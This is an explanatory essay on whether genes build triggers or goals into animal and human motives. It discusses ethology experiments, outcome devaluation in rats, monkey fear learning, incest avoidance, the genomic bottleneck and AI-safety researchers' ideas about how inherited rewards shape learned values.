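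Buller and Hagen therefore agree that what a motive did for our ancestors does not tell us what the motive is about. Jealousy may have evolved because it helped people keep their mates and so have more surviving children, but the jealous man wants his partner to stop seeing her friend. Hagen considers it nonsensical to say that he also has an unconscious desire to increase his fitness. They still disagree about how much evolutionary theory can add to what we know about people's motives. Buller thinks it explains only why our familiar motives evolved instead of others, while Hagen expects it to help psychologists find processes and feelings that people overlook or misdescribe.

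## How to tell a trigger from a goal

Buller and Hagen mostly interpreted examples to argue about what motives are directed at. Researchers who study animals can test whether a behaviour depends on a trigger or on a represented goal by changing what an animal senses, or what its behaviour achieves, and watching what it does next. Such experiments on human families would be unethical, but a few unusual customs have created roughly similar conditions.

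### The goose and the missing egg

The best-known triggers come from classical ethology, the approach to animal behaviour that Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen developed in the 1930s. They held that an animal often responds to only one or two features of a thing, such as its colour or shape. They called such a feature a sign stimulus. An "innate releasing mechanism" in the nervous system detects the feature and sets off a particular fixed action pattern. This is a sequence of movements that runs to its end once begun and takes much the same form in every member of the species of the relevant sex and age.

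In spring, male three-spined sticklebacks develop red bellies and attack other males that enter their territories. Tinbergen showed them model fish and found that they attacked even very crude ones if the underside was red.

The standard example is the greylag goose, which Lorenz and Tinbergen studied in *Taxis and instinctive behaviour pattern in egg-rolling by the Greylag goose* (1938). When an egg lies outside the nest, the goose stretches its neck over it and rolls it back with the underside of its bill. If someone takes the egg away after the movement has started, the goose still draws its bill back to the nest.

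Part of the movement does depend on the egg. While pulling, the goose moves its bill from side to side, which keeps the egg from rolling off. These corrections stop when the egg is gone, and the bill comes straight back. Lorenz and Tinbergen called the side-to-side movement a taxis and distinguished it from the fixed pull. So even the textbook case of a trigger includes a small feedback loop, which keeps the egg against the bill but does not stop the pull when the egg is gone.

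Geese also retrieve golf balls and door knobs. Tinbergen found that a goose offered an egg and a volleyball chose the volleyball. Ethologists call the volleyball a supernormal stimulus, an artificial object that exaggerates the features an animal responds to and gets a stronger response than the natural object. Large, smooth, round things near a nest were nearly always eggs in the past, so a preference for bigger ones probably did little harm.

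A goose's attempt to retrieve a volleyball is weaker evidence of a trigger than its continued pulling after an egg has been removed. A goose that wanted its eggs back might mistake the volleyball for an especially fine egg, and this would no more show that it lacked a goal than picking up the sugar by mistake shows that a man didn't want salt. The continued pulling is harder to explain as a mistake about what is there, because the goose's steering movements stop when the egg disappears.

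### Changing what an action achieves

To find out whether a behaviour is controlled by its cue or its outcome, an experimenter has to separate the two, because they normally occur together. When a goose sees an egg outside its nest, for example, it rolls the egg back in. If the animal carries on when the outcome has become impossible or worthless, the cue controls the behaviour. If it stops, or finds another way to reach the same outcome, it probably represents the outcome in some form.

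But the animal must have had a chance to learn about the change. A woman who walks to a noodle shop without knowing it has shut is still pursuing a goal. The experimenter has to let the animal discover that the outcome is worthless in some way other than by performing the action, since even an animal with no goals can learn to stop doing something that has unpleasant results.

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson described a way to tell a trigger from a goal in rats, now known as outcome devaluation. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food, and were also given a different food regardless of what they did. The experimenters then took the rats away from the lever and made some ill after they ate the food they had worked for, and others ill after they ate the free food, so that each rat came to dislike one of the two. Finally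 the rats went back to the lever, which now delivered nothing. Those that had learned to dislike the food they used to earn pressed significantly less than those that had learned to dislike the free food.

This design rules out several simpler explanations. All the rats had been ill, so illness alone cannot explain the difference. They had all practised pressing the lever in the same way, so a simple habit of pressing it on sight would have been equally strong in both groups. The lever delivered nothing in the test, so no rat could learn to press less by getting a food it now disliked. To press less, a rat had to combine two things it had learned on separate occasions, that pressing brings this food and that this food is nasty.

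Later experimenters trained each rat to press two levers in the same box, one for pellets and one for sugar solution, and then let it have its fill of one of the two foods. Normal rats cut back mainly on the lever for the food they had just had. A full stomach or a general reluctance to press would have reduced pressing on both levers.

The rats in the 1981 experiment did not stop pressing altogether, and Dickinson suspected that the remaining presses were habits, set off by the sight of the lever whatever the food was worth. Longer training often makes a rat's behaviour more habitual. In one experiment, rats with a great deal of practice went on pressing a lever for food they no longer wanted, but they cut back on pulling a chain for food they no longer wanted. The length of training is therefore not the only thing that matters, and the same animal can have a goal in one task and a habit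 in another. (Some other rats have stayed sensitive to the value of the food after 60 days of training.)

A person who has driven to the same office for ten years may turn towards it on a Saturday when she meant to go to the beach. The turn is a trigger response, but she learned it, originally as a way of getting to work. So whether a behaviour is a trigger response is a separate question from whether it is inherited.

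### Appetites and set points

Hunger appears to make a rat work harder for a new food only after the rat has learned, by eating it while hungry, that the food is good in that state. Bernard Balleine tested this in the early 1990s. He trained rats to press a lever for an unfamiliar food while they were well fed, then made them hungry and tested them without giving them any food. They pressed no more than before, but rats that had previously eaten the new food while hungry did press more.

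Hunger in this case affects how much the rat values a particular food, and the rat learns from experience which foods to value and how to get them, for example by pressing a lever. It inherits the appetite but has to learn the specific goal.

Researchers can also separate the cue from the outcome in appetite's feedback loop. Leptin is one of the hormones that signal how much fat the body has stored, and some mice have a mutation that stops them making it. They eat as if they were starving and become enormously fat, but injections of leptin make them eat less. Their brains are responding to the hormone, not to the fat itself. In ordinary mice this makes no difference, because leptin and fat rise and fall together.

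Loops for other quantities can use learned behaviour. Rats in a cold room will learn to press a lever that turns on a heat lamp, and they press less often if the lamp is stronger. If cold simply triggered a fixed number of presses, the rats would not adjust in this way. They press about as much as they need to keep warm, using a device that no wild rat has encountered. In the set-point sense, then, their inherited machinery has the goal of staying within a range of temperatures.

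This is consistent with the argument against a general fitness maximiser. Tooby and Cosmides accept that some psychological mechanisms do seek goals, because they regulate behaviour until the animal reaches a state that it represents internally. They think people confuse these mechanisms with evolution itself because selection also involves a kind of feedback, in which designs that work badly leave fewer copies. But the rat's feedback loop measures warmth in one rat within minutes, while selection works through births and deaths in a population over many generations.

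### What monkeys learn to fear

People may learn some fears more easily than others, just as rats connect illness with a smell more readily than with a sound. Many people are afraid of snakes, spiders and heights, but few are afraid of hammers or electrical sockets, which are at least as likely to hurt them. In 1971 the psychologist Martin Seligman suggested that people inherit a readiness, which he called preparedness, to learn fears of things that endangered their ancestors.

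It is difficult to test in people whether genes fix a goal or only a trigger. Several experimenters gave volunteers mild electric shocks while showing them pictures of snakes and flowers, and found that after the shocks stopped, the volunteers kept sweating in response to the snakes for longer than to the flowers. Others could not repeat the result. Sweating is also a poor measure of fear, and the volunteers had been hearing about snakes since childhood.

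*Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys* (Cook and Mineka, 1989) avoided these problems by using laboratory-colony monkeys that had never seen a snake. Such monkeys usually aren't afraid of snakes at first, but earlier work had shown that most quickly become afraid after watching a wild-reared monkey react to one with terror. The study tested whether they would learn to fear anything another monkey seemed to fear.

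Cook and Mineka filmed two monkeys reacting fearfully to a live snake and a very large toy one. They edited the film to replace the snake with either a smaller toy snake or silk flowers, so the monkey on screen behaved identically in both versions. The fear had to match because observers learn more fear from a more frightened monkey, and a real monkey would not have been frightened of flowers.

In the first experiment, each of 22 monkeys watched either the snake version or the flower version, in 12 sessions over three or four weeks. Each session included 12 one-minute scenes of fear, for a total of 144 minutes. Before and after the sessions, the experimenters placed a toy snake or some flowers in an open box with food at the far side, and timed how long the monkey took to reach over for the food, up to 60 seconds. They also counted 12 kinds of distress behaviour, such as grimacing, clutching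 the cage and backing away.

Before the films, both groups reached quickly and showed little distress. Afterwards, the monkeys that had watched the snake version took significantly longer to reach over a toy snake than over a wooden block, and were more distressed by it. Those that had watched the flower version still reached over flowers as quickly as over blocks.

The second experiment used 20 monkeys, a toy crocodile and a toy rabbit. Every monkey saw both toys on film, with the same displays of fear. In one version the filmed monkey seemed terrified of the crocodile and calm with the rabbit, and in the other the reverse. Monkeys that watched the first version came to fear the crocodile. Those that watched the second feared neither toy, and their distress at the rabbit fell. If seeing fear had made the monkeys nervous of reptiles, the second group should have become afraid of the crocodile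 too.

In a companion experiment, monkeys learned to use filmed flowers as a signal for food about as fast as they learned to use filmed snakes, so inattention to the flowers probably doesn't explain the missing fear. The monkeys could learn about flowers, but apparently not to fear them, at least under these conditions. The group was small, so the result doesn't prove that monkeys can never acquire this fear.

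In related experiments by Mineka and Cook, monkeys acquired a significant fear of snakes after a single session. All the observers were upset the first time they watched a frightened monkey, but only those that could see the snake were still upset in later sessions. The others seem to have got used to seeing fear with no visible cause.

It is less clear what the monkeys inherit. It might be something like a template of a snake, or a sensitivity to features that snakes and crocodiles share. Surveys suggest that people fear animals they find slimy, fast or unpredictable, but the toys were none of these. There is also little direct evidence that crocodiles preyed on rhesus monkeys, so the crocodile results might reflect a readiness to fear snakes that extends to other reptiles. Cook and Mineka proposed testing monkeys' responses to turtles, which never hunted monkeys, and testing primates from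 places without dangerous snakes.

Ohman and Mineka (2001), in *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness*, go further and propose an evolved fear module, a specialised system centred on the amygdala, deep in the brain. They suggest that dangers from the evolutionary past activate it most readily, that it works automatically, and that conscious thought has little control over it. This lack of conscious control fits the monkeys' behaviour with the toys and that of many people who cannot pick up a snake they know is harmless, both cases in which the cue sets off fear without any danger.

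A monkey that has acquired this fear now has something to avoid, and may do so in flexible ways. But it acquired the fear by watching another monkey. Its genes made some fears easy to learn, but it still needed experience to learn them.

### Lehrman's objection to "innate"

Lorenz described fixed action patterns as innate, and one might say the same of the monkeys' bias. In 1953 the American psychologist Daniel Lehrman published a long attack on this use of the word. He thought that calling a behaviour innate seemed to explain it but discouraged research into how it develops.

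Ethologists often relied on experiments in which an animal reared alone still performed the behaviour. Lehrman replied that such an experiment shows only that the animal did not need the experiences it had missed. An isolated animal still has light, warmth, food and its own body to learn from. He cited rats that grew up with nothing to carry and later failed to build proper nests when given the materials. Carrying things might help a rat develop nest-building, even if no other rat teaches it. Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt, a student of Lorenz's, objected that those rats were tested in a strange cage and were too busy exploring it, and that many similar rats did build nests in their home cages. His objection weakens the example, but Lehrman's point about isolation experiments doesn't depend on it.

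One of the ethologists' own results shows why caution is needed in deciding what an animal has inherited. Lorenz and Tinbergen found that some young birds took fright at a cardboard shape passing overhead if it had a short neck, like a hawk, but not if it had a long one, like a goose. This looked like an inherited response to hawks, but other researchers failed to repeat the result with chickens and ducklings. A later explanation is that the birds had got used to the shapes they saw most often, which were geese, and were alarmed by rarer ones. If so, they inherited a wariness of unfamiliar things in the sky and learned to tell hawks from geese.

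Lehrman's objection applies to the monkeys too. They had never seen a snake, but other experiences in the laboratory may have helped to produce the bias. Cook and Mineka's design rules out earlier learning about snakes or flowers, but they say only that an evolutionary origin is highly likely, and they call for stricter tests.

This objection does not affect the test for goals, which examines what controls a behaviour now (mechanism, in Tinbergen's terms). Lehrman was asking how behaviour develops (ontogeny). An experimenter can show that a goose's pull does not depend on the egg without knowing how goslings grow up.

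### Growing up together

The best evidence of a trigger in people comes from the avoidance of incest. Children of close relatives are more likely to inherit two copies of the same harmful gene variant, and so to be ill or die young. Selection would therefore favour a tendency to avoid mating with relatives. Like a tendency to help kin, it would have to rely on cues. In 1891 the Finnish scholar Edward Westermarck suggested that one cue is living closely together in childhood, and that people who do so feel little sexual attraction to each other as adults.

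Siblings usually grow up together, so we cannot tell from ordinary families whether people are responding to kinship or to a shared childhood. A custom in Taiwan separated the two. Until the middle of the twentieth century, some families took in a baby girl, raised her with their son, and married the two when they grew up. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf used thousands of cases from household registers to compare these "minor" marriages with ones in which the bride arrived as an adult. Couples in minor marriages had around 30 per cent fewer children and divorced roughly three times as often.

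Everyone involved knew that the couple were not related, and the families wanted grandchildren. If the young people's feelings had followed the risk of inbreeding, or the aim of having descendants, these marriages should have gone as well as any others. In fact their feelings seem to have followed the cue, at some cost to their reproduction. (Most of the couples did still have children, so the effect was a reduction in desire and not a complete block.)

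Critics have pointed out that minor marriages were cheap and carried little prestige, and that many of the adopted girls were badly treated, any of which might make a marriage unhappy. Wolf's best reply was that marriages did worst when the girl had joined the family before she was about three. Low prestige does not explain that, although girls who came as babies may have been treated differently in other ways.

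The other famous case is the Israeli kibbutzim, collective farms where small groups of children of the same age used to live together in communal houses. Joseph Shepher looked at 2,769 marriages of people who had grown up in kibbutzim and found fewer than twenty between members of the same group. He reported that none of those couples had been together without a break for their first six years. Parents had not forbidden marriages within a group, and some would have welcomed them.

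These figures are weaker evidence of an aversion than they seem. A group had only a few members of the opposite sex, women often marry men a little older than themselves, and young people left for military service at the age when many meet a partner. Few people would have married within their group even without an aversion. Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai interviewed people raised in kibbutzim and reported in 2009 that many remembered being attracted to members of their group and few remembered disgust. The Taiwanese evidence is stronger because those couples did marry, so Wolf could compare how their marriages turned out.

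Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, note that both cases involved unusual childhoods, and that marriage and birth records measure desire only indirectly. They instead studied ordinary siblings, surveying more than 600 people, mostly of student age. They proposed that the mind uses two cues to estimate how closely related someone is: seeing one's own mother look after that person as a newborn, and the number of years the two lived together while growing up. The first cue is very reliable, but only the older sibling can have seen it.

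They argue that a child could not work out such cues from scratch. To learn that living together goes with being related, it would already have to know who its relatives were. So the choice of cues, at least, must be inherited. (A child could also be told who its relatives are, which is why the researchers tested the effect of beliefs separately.)

They predicted that years of living together would matter only for people who lacked the better cue. They measured helping by the favours a person had done a sibling in the past month and by willingness to donate a kidney. They also asked people how disgusting they would find sexual contact with a sibling, and how wrong they considered incest between a brother and sister who were strangers to them. The table gives each measure's correlation with years of living together, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

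| Measure | Had not seen mother with the newborn | Had seen mother with the newborn |
|---|---|---|
| Helping the sibling | 0.41 (185 pairs) | 0.05 (102 pairs) |
| Judging sibling incest wrong | 0.38 (47 people) | −0.01 (27 people) |
| Disgust, by ranking | 0.33 (114 people) | −0.10 (129 people) |
| Disgust, by rating (men only) | 0.24 (156 pairs) | −0.18 (90 pairs) |

The left-hand column fits the prediction, though the effects are moderate. A correlation of 0.41 means years of living together account for about 17 per cent of the variation in helping, and one of 0.24 means about 6 per cent. The right-hand column also fits, since none of its figures is reliably different from zero in the predicted direction. People who had seen their mother with the newborn tended to be helpful and averse to incest however long they had lived with the sibling. Those who had not seen this reached the same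 level only after 14 to 18 years together.

The most relevant result comes from people who knew that their older siblings were not blood relatives, because they were step-siblings or adopted. Those who had lived with the sibling longer were still more willing to help them (a correlation of 0.38) and, among men, more disgusted by the idea of sex with them (0.47). As in Taiwan, feelings followed the cue of living together even when the people were not related.

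This result comes from only 22 and 16 pairs. Lieberman and colleagues also used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the direction the researchers expected. The usual two-tailed tests would double the probabilities of getting such results by chance from 0.04 and 0.03 to 0.08 and 0.06, both above the conventional threshold of 0.05. The larger samples are more reliable evidence that living together matters, but most of the siblings in them really were related.

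Parts of the pattern have other possible explanations. People may do more favours for a sibling because they know them better, without any mechanism for detecting kin. That would not explain why long co-residence would also increase disgust, or why judgements about incest correlated with years spent living with a sibling of the opposite sex but not of the same sex. The drop between the two columns may be partly due to how the groups were defined. Everyone in the right-hand column had lived with the sibling from the sibling's birth, so for most of them the number of years would depend mainly on the age difference, which makes a correlation harder to detect. The researchers also acknowledge that people might be responding to some other cue that tends to accompany the two measured.

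Among people with older siblings, those who believed that a sibling was a closer relative tended to help that sibling more, even after the researchers allowed for years together, but they did not tend to feel more sexual aversion. This makes sense if the aversion is largely triggered by growing up together and can't be chosen, while helping also depends on what people think and whom they have decided to look after, which can include a brother they have only just met.

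If the account is right, these cues work the way Hagen thought bodily symmetry did. They affect whom a person wants to help and whom she finds attractive, even if she doesn't know what inbreeding is.

### Why "goals or only triggers" is a false choice

The view that genes build only triggers fits the goose that keeps pulling after the egg is gone, and it fits sexual aversion fairly well. It does not fit the rats in the cold room, whose inherited machinery keeps them within a range of temperatures by whatever means they have learned. It does not fit the monkeys very well either, because they inherited a readiness to acquire a fear of snakes, which is neither a response to snakes nor a goal of avoiding them.

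Inherited mechanisms vary in how much they leave to experience. A reflex leaves almost nothing. An appetite fixes roughly what the animal needs, and the animal learns where to find it and how to get it. A learning bias leaves even the object of the emotion partly to experience. More than one mechanism can contribute to the same act. A hungry rat may press a lever partly because it wants the pellet and partly out of habit, and the proportions can change with practice.

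Where these mechanisms do contain goals, the goals are things like warmth, which an animal can detect in time to act on it. To show by the same method that an animal had the goal of reproducing, an experimenter would have to change how many descendants an action led to while keeping the food, warmth, sex and company it brought the same. The animal would then have to change its behaviour once it had the chance to learn of the difference. Some people would pass this test. For example, a couple who move to a better fertility clinic after learning that theirs has a poor record are adjusting their behaviour to bring about a birth.

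## What a genome can specify in a brain

A couple who change fertility clinics want a child, but their persistence does not show whether they inherited that goal or formed it from other wishes and what they have learned about babies. Two arguments against inheritance rest on real limits, but neither rules out as much as it may seem to. One is that the human genome, a person's complete set of DNA, is far too small to describe a brain. The other is that genes cannot build a link to a concept the brain has yet to learn.

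### Why DNA cannot list the brain's connections

Each position in DNA holds one of four chemical letters, so it carries at most two bits of information (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question). The human genome has about 3.1 billion positions, so it can hold about 6.2 billion bits, or 0.8 gigabytes. Each person carries a second copy, but it adds little because it is nearly identical to the first.

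A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons and perhaps 100 trillion synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another. A complete list of these connections would have to state which neuron each synapse leads to. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes a little over 36 bits, because 36 yes-or-no questions can separate only about 69 billion possibilities. The whole list would need about 3,600 trillion bits, or 450,000 gigabytes, nearly 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

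The neuroscientist Anthony Zador made this kind of calculation well known in *A critique of pure learning* (2019). He used slightly rounder numbers and concluded that the genome is at least a million times too small, though his figures give a factor of about 600,000. The real shortfall is probably larger than either number, because much of human DNA has no known function and the rest has to serve the whole body. Even if each neuron's connections were chosen from its nearest million neurons, specifying each one would take 20 bits instead of 36, and the list would still be more than 300,000 times too long.

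A small animal's genome has enough room to specify every connection between its neurons. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, and their pattern is largely the same in every worm of an inbred strain. A table with a yes-or-no entry for every possible pair of neurons would take about 91,000 bits, and the worm's genome can hold about 200 million bits.

Human DNA does not list the brain's connections one by one, but it could still determine much of the wiring. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" takes one line and fully specifies a grid of any size. A small genome can likewise specify a large wiring pattern, though it limits how irregular that pattern can be. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) therefore goes too far in calling inherited information "fundamentally insufficient to pre-wire a fully specified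 nervous system".

The calculation is also no evidence against any particular inherited drive, such as a fear of snakes or a liking for babies. Suppose a brain has 8,000 types of neuron, each recognisable by the molecules on its surface. Naming one type takes 13 bits, so a rule that one type connects to another takes 26 bits, which 13 letters of DNA can hold. Real genes are much longer than that, and building the types of neuron takes genes too. But even a drive that needed 10,000 letters of its own would use only about one part in 300,000 of the genome.

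### Small genomes that build working networks

Zador calls the mismatch between genome and brain the genomic bottleneck. He thinks animals inherit most of their behaviour through this bottleneck and that clever learning contributes little, because many animals function well too soon after birth to have learned much. A colt can walk within hours, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and layouts, and pups raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents. On Zador's account, the mice inherit rules for wiring neurons, and that wiring produces their digging behaviour.

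Experience can also supply details that inherited rules leave open. When young rats first explore outside the nest, certain brain cells become active when the rats are in particular places, and so form a map. The tendency to form such maps is innate, but the contents of each map depend on where the rat is.

Zador suggests that the bottleneck may even be useful, since rules short enough to pass through it have to be fairly general and so may work in new situations. He points out that one lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours, so human ancestors could have evolved a bigger one. This is weak evidence, because most of the lungfish's extra DNA consists of repeated sequences with no known role in wiring. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) likens evolution to lossy compression, which shrinks a file by discarding detail. The file in this comparison is ancestral experience, but the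 match is loose because an animal's DNA does not record its experiences.

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi, Zador and colleagues (2024) tested whether a small set of rules could build a network that works without further training. They used artificial neural networks, in which simple units pass numbers to one another and each connection has a weight that sets its strength. A large "p-network", representing the animal's brain, did the task using weights produced by a much smaller "g-network", representing the genome. Each unit in the p-network had a label of ones and zeros, loosely modelled on the molecules that real neurons use to recognise each other. Given the labels of two units, the g-network produced the weight of the connection between them.

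The researchers trained the p-network for a while, trained the g-network to reproduce the resulting weights, and then rebuilt the p-network from the g-network's imperfect copy. They repeated this cycle 500 times for the simplest task, recognising handwritten digits. Finally, they tested a p-network with only the weights the g-network gave it.

| Task | Size of p-network relative to g-network | Correct before any training | Correct after ordinary full training |
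|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 92 times | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would give 10 per cent accuracy in each task. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights in the digit network, its accuracy fell to that level, so the g-network had captured which connections should be strong, not just the general spread of weights. In the video game BeamRider, where the player shoots at enemy ships, a p-network about 3,500 times larger than its g-network played nearly as well in its first few games as a fully trained network.

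Some evidence suggests that compression favours general rules. In a simulation where a cheetah gets points for moving forward, ordinary networks often learned to make it tumble or slide on its back. Networks built from a g-network 4.9 times smaller made it run normally, and they adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by half. But the compressed digit network was slightly slower than a random one at learning to recognise clothes. The compressed photograph network started ahead of an untrained one and then improved along the same path, so it had inherited a better starting point without learning any faster.

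Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, applied the method to memory. They built networks from copies of a single module of 20 to 80 units, adding a copy each time the task became harder. In one task, the network read a string of ones and zeros and reported whether the last two digits contained an odd or even number of ones, then the last three, and so on up to the last N. The modules were identical, but the connections from each module to the next had to differ. A g-network with three layers of 16 units generated these connections.

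With modules of 80 units and N = 40, there are about 243,000 of these connections, and by a rough count the g-network needs only about 3,000 adjustable numbers to produce them. With modules of fewer than 60 units, the networks it built also withstood random changes to their connections better than directly trained networks did.

The training method in both experiments gave the artificial genome help that a real one does not get, by calculating how to adjust each of its numbers to reduce errors. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that copying learned weights back into the g-network resembles Lamarckian evolution, in which offspring inherit what their parents learned. They say the net effect is similar to Darwinian evolution, but selection might take far longer to find the same rules, or might never find them. A 2022 model by Stöckl, Lang and Maass avoids this problem. *Building functional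 and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) reports that they ran an evolutionary search over the probabilities that one type of cell connects to another, and that the resulting networks had an innate ability to control movement.

None of these models comes close to a ratio of 600,000, but they show that a genome much smaller than a network can give the network skills from the start. They don't show whether a genome can also give it goals. The BeamRider network might represent the score, or it might only respond to patterns on the screen. Nobody ran a test equivalent to making a rat's food unpleasant, which could have distinguished the two.

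### Whether genes can reach a learned concept

Alex Turner, who works on making AI systems safe, proposed a different limit in 2022. He had been considering how to make an AI care about trees when nobody can say in advance where in the trained network its concept of a tree will be. He thought genes would face the same difficulty with a human concept such as death. His argument runs as follows:

1. To make people fear death as such, genes would have to build a circuit that responds when a person thinks about death and not otherwise.
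2. People learn the concept of death, and the neurons that come to carry it are not predictable.
3. Genes can build a link only to neurons that are identifiable before the learning happens.
4. So genes cannot attach fear to the concept of death directly.

Turner applies the same reasoning to thoughts about power, status and family. A much larger genome would face the same problem. He accepts that genes can build circuits that respond to the senses, such as a detector for cute faces, because the nerve cells leaving the eye are in predictable places.

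Step 1 is true only of a fear that is about death. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objects that animals have countless adaptations for staying alive, such as the secondary eyes that jumping spiders use to detect predators behind them. He says that such eyes hardcode a fear of death. In the terms used here, avoiding death is part of the eyes' evolved function, and a spider can have them without any concept of death. People may likewise inherit fears of heights or suffocation and later work out what these dangers have in common. Turner's argument does not apply to such fears.

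Step 2 is right that the concept of death is learned. Most children understand only from about five to seven that death is permanent and happens to everyone, and what they learn about it depends partly on what adults tell them. But how predictable a learned concept's location in the brain is varies by degree. Most people have an area for recognising faces in roughly the same part of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and genes could link that whole area to something else. Turner replies that people blind from birth develop very different functional areas and still care about other people, so a circuit that checked the usual place cannot be the main reason why anyone cares. This is a good reply about caring for people, and a similar genetic link is even less plausible for death, since no known brain area is devoted to it.

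Step 3 is the most doubtful. A newly hatched chick follows almost any large moving thing, which is normally its mother, and soon learns to recognise her. Genes can supply a crude detector of large moving things, and learning can then link it to the chick's detailed representation of its mother, wherever in the brain that forms. Some of Turner's critics propose a similar role for the evolutionarily old circuits that regulate the body. If the cortex learns to predict a racing heart or an empty stomach, its concepts of danger and food will be connected to those circuits from the beginning. Turner accepts cases like the chick's but counts them as indirect because they start from a sensory cue. He doubts that anyone has shown the same for abstract concepts.

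Turner is probably right if "directly" means that genes supply a ready-made connection between fear and the concept of death. He put the chance that genes have access to several such concepts at 3 per cent, partly because of Lehrman's criticism of the word "innate", though the number is only a personal judgement. But it does not follow that genes cannot reliably lead people to fear death.

Miller objects more generally that genes never need to locate anything in an adult brain. Miller argues that variants that happen to build a better brain spread, just as variants that build a better spine do, and that Turner's argument, if it worked, would rule out spines too. This objection conflates how a trait spreads with how it develops. Selection could favour people who feared death, but some process would still have to produce the fear in each child. A spine grows from cells whose types and positions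 are much the same in every embryo, whereas a concept of death depends on what a child hears and sees. Miller is right, however, that our failure to think of a developmental process is weak evidence that none exists.

### Inherited rewards and learned goals

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, has a detailed proposal for how genes could influence what people want without access to people's concepts. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, last revised in January 2026, he divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem takes up more than 90 per cent of the brain and includes the cortex. It starts with random connections and becomes useful to the animal only through experience. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem at the base of the brain, contains inherited circuits. Some of these produce behaviour by themselves,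 and others send the Learning Subsystem signals such as rewards.

Byrnes's main example is a mouse that runs from a dark shape expanding overhead, which is often a bird diving at it. The mouse's visual cortex may learn to recognise such shapes, but genes cannot wire the neurons that learn this to the circuit for running away, because no one can predict which neurons they will be. The superior colliculus, a separate visual centre in the brainstem, does not have to learn what to detect. This explains why the brain processes sight twice, which some writers have taken for clumsy design.

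Rewards allow inherited preferences to spread to things that genes do not specify. Suppose a child tastes cake, and inherited circuits respond to the sugar with a reward signal. In a simple learning rule, each reward moves the value of whatever came before it halfway toward the reward's own value. If cake has a value of 1, the sight of the bakery starts at 0 and rises to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 over three visits. The street that leads to the bakery can then gain value from it. No gene has to build a link to the neurons for "bakery", because the rule changes whichever connections were active at the time.

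Byrnes distinguishes innate drives, which are the sources of these rewards, from explicit goals such as getting out of debt, which develop when the drives act on what a person has learned. A wish for children could also develop this way. A girl who enjoys holding her baby cousin may learn that adults can have babies of their own and come to want one. Her represented goal would then depend partly on inherited rewards, though no gene contained the idea of having a child. Since nobody can sense inclusive fitness, the reward signals would have to come from things like a baby's face or the cues that siblings seem to use to recognize each other as kin.

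Studies of cell types give Byrnes's division some support. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) reviews recent atlases that sort mouse brain cells by which genes are active in them. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain by far the greatest variety of neurons. The cortex has many more neurons but largely repeats the same types, as one might expect if it is general-purpose machinery for learning. In rodents, stimulating particular cell groups in the steering regions can produce thirst, itch or nausea.

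That pattern does not show that the cortex starts out random, because repeated cell types could still have inherited differences in how they connect. Chen and Macosko also used the division between learning and steering to explain the atlases rather than testing it against rival explanations, and their preprint has not been peer reviewed. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes a related proposal from 2016, in which evolution gave the brain many specific cost functions (measures of error) that train different parts of the cortex. That proposal differs from Byrnes's account mainly in emphasis.

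It is still unclear how much of the brain learns from scratch. Byrnes includes the amygdala among the parts that do, whereas Ohman and Mineka put it at the centre of their inherited fear module. The two views are compatible if the amygdala learns what to fear but gets some of its training signals from inherited detectors elsewhere. Monkeys raised without seeing faces prefer faces when they first see them. An inherited face area could explain this, but a brainstem circuit that directs attention could explain it equally well. Zador's claim that most behaviour is innate is compatible with Byrnes's claim that 90 per cent of the human brain learns from scratch, because Zador is counting behaviours across the animal kingdom and Byrnes is measuring brain volume.

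### What heritability measures

Miller's main criticism of Turner was based on twin studies. Turner and his colleague Quintin Pope had argued that human values are learned and develop from fairly crude inherited rewards. Miller called this a relatively "Blank Slate" theory and replied that political, religious and moral values are all moderately heritable. He also cited a 2015 review of twin studies, covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs, in which the average heritability was 0.49.

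Heritability is the share of the differences among people in a population that goes with genetic differences among them. Researchers often estimate it by comparing identical twins, who have almost exactly the same DNA, with fraternal twins, who on average share half of the genetic variants that differ between people. Suppose researchers ask twins how much they value tradition, and the answers correlate at 0.5 for identical pairs and 0.3 for fraternal pairs. If h is heritability and c is the effect of growing up in the same family, then in the simplest model:

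- identical twins: h + c = 0.5
- fraternal twins: ½h + c = 0.3

Subtracting the second line from the first gives ½h = 0.2, so h is 0.4 and c is 0.1. The remaining 0.5 covers everything that makes identical twins differ, including measurement error. The model assumes that families and friends treat identical twins no more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect the trait. If they do treat identical twins more alike in these ways, 0.4 is too high.

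Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait within one population that is due to genetic differences. A heritability of 0.4 for respect for tradition therefore doesn't mean that genes supply 40 per cent of any one person's respect for it. Heritability can also change while everyone's genes stay the same. If genetic differences contribute 4 units of variation and everything else contributes 6, heritability is 4/10, or 0.4. If schools and homes then become more alike, so that everything else contributes only 4 units, heritability rises to 4/8, or 0.5.

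Heritability does not show what the genome specifies. Genes play a large part in building hands with five fingers, but the heritability of finger number is low because most differences in it come from accidents. Conversely, the philosopher Ned Block pointed out that when only women wore earrings in America, wearing them was highly heritable because it went with a genetic difference between the sexes, even though no gene specified earrings. If genes built an identical desire for children in everyone, that desire would have a heritability of zero, so the heritability of family size does not by itself show whether genes specify such a desire.

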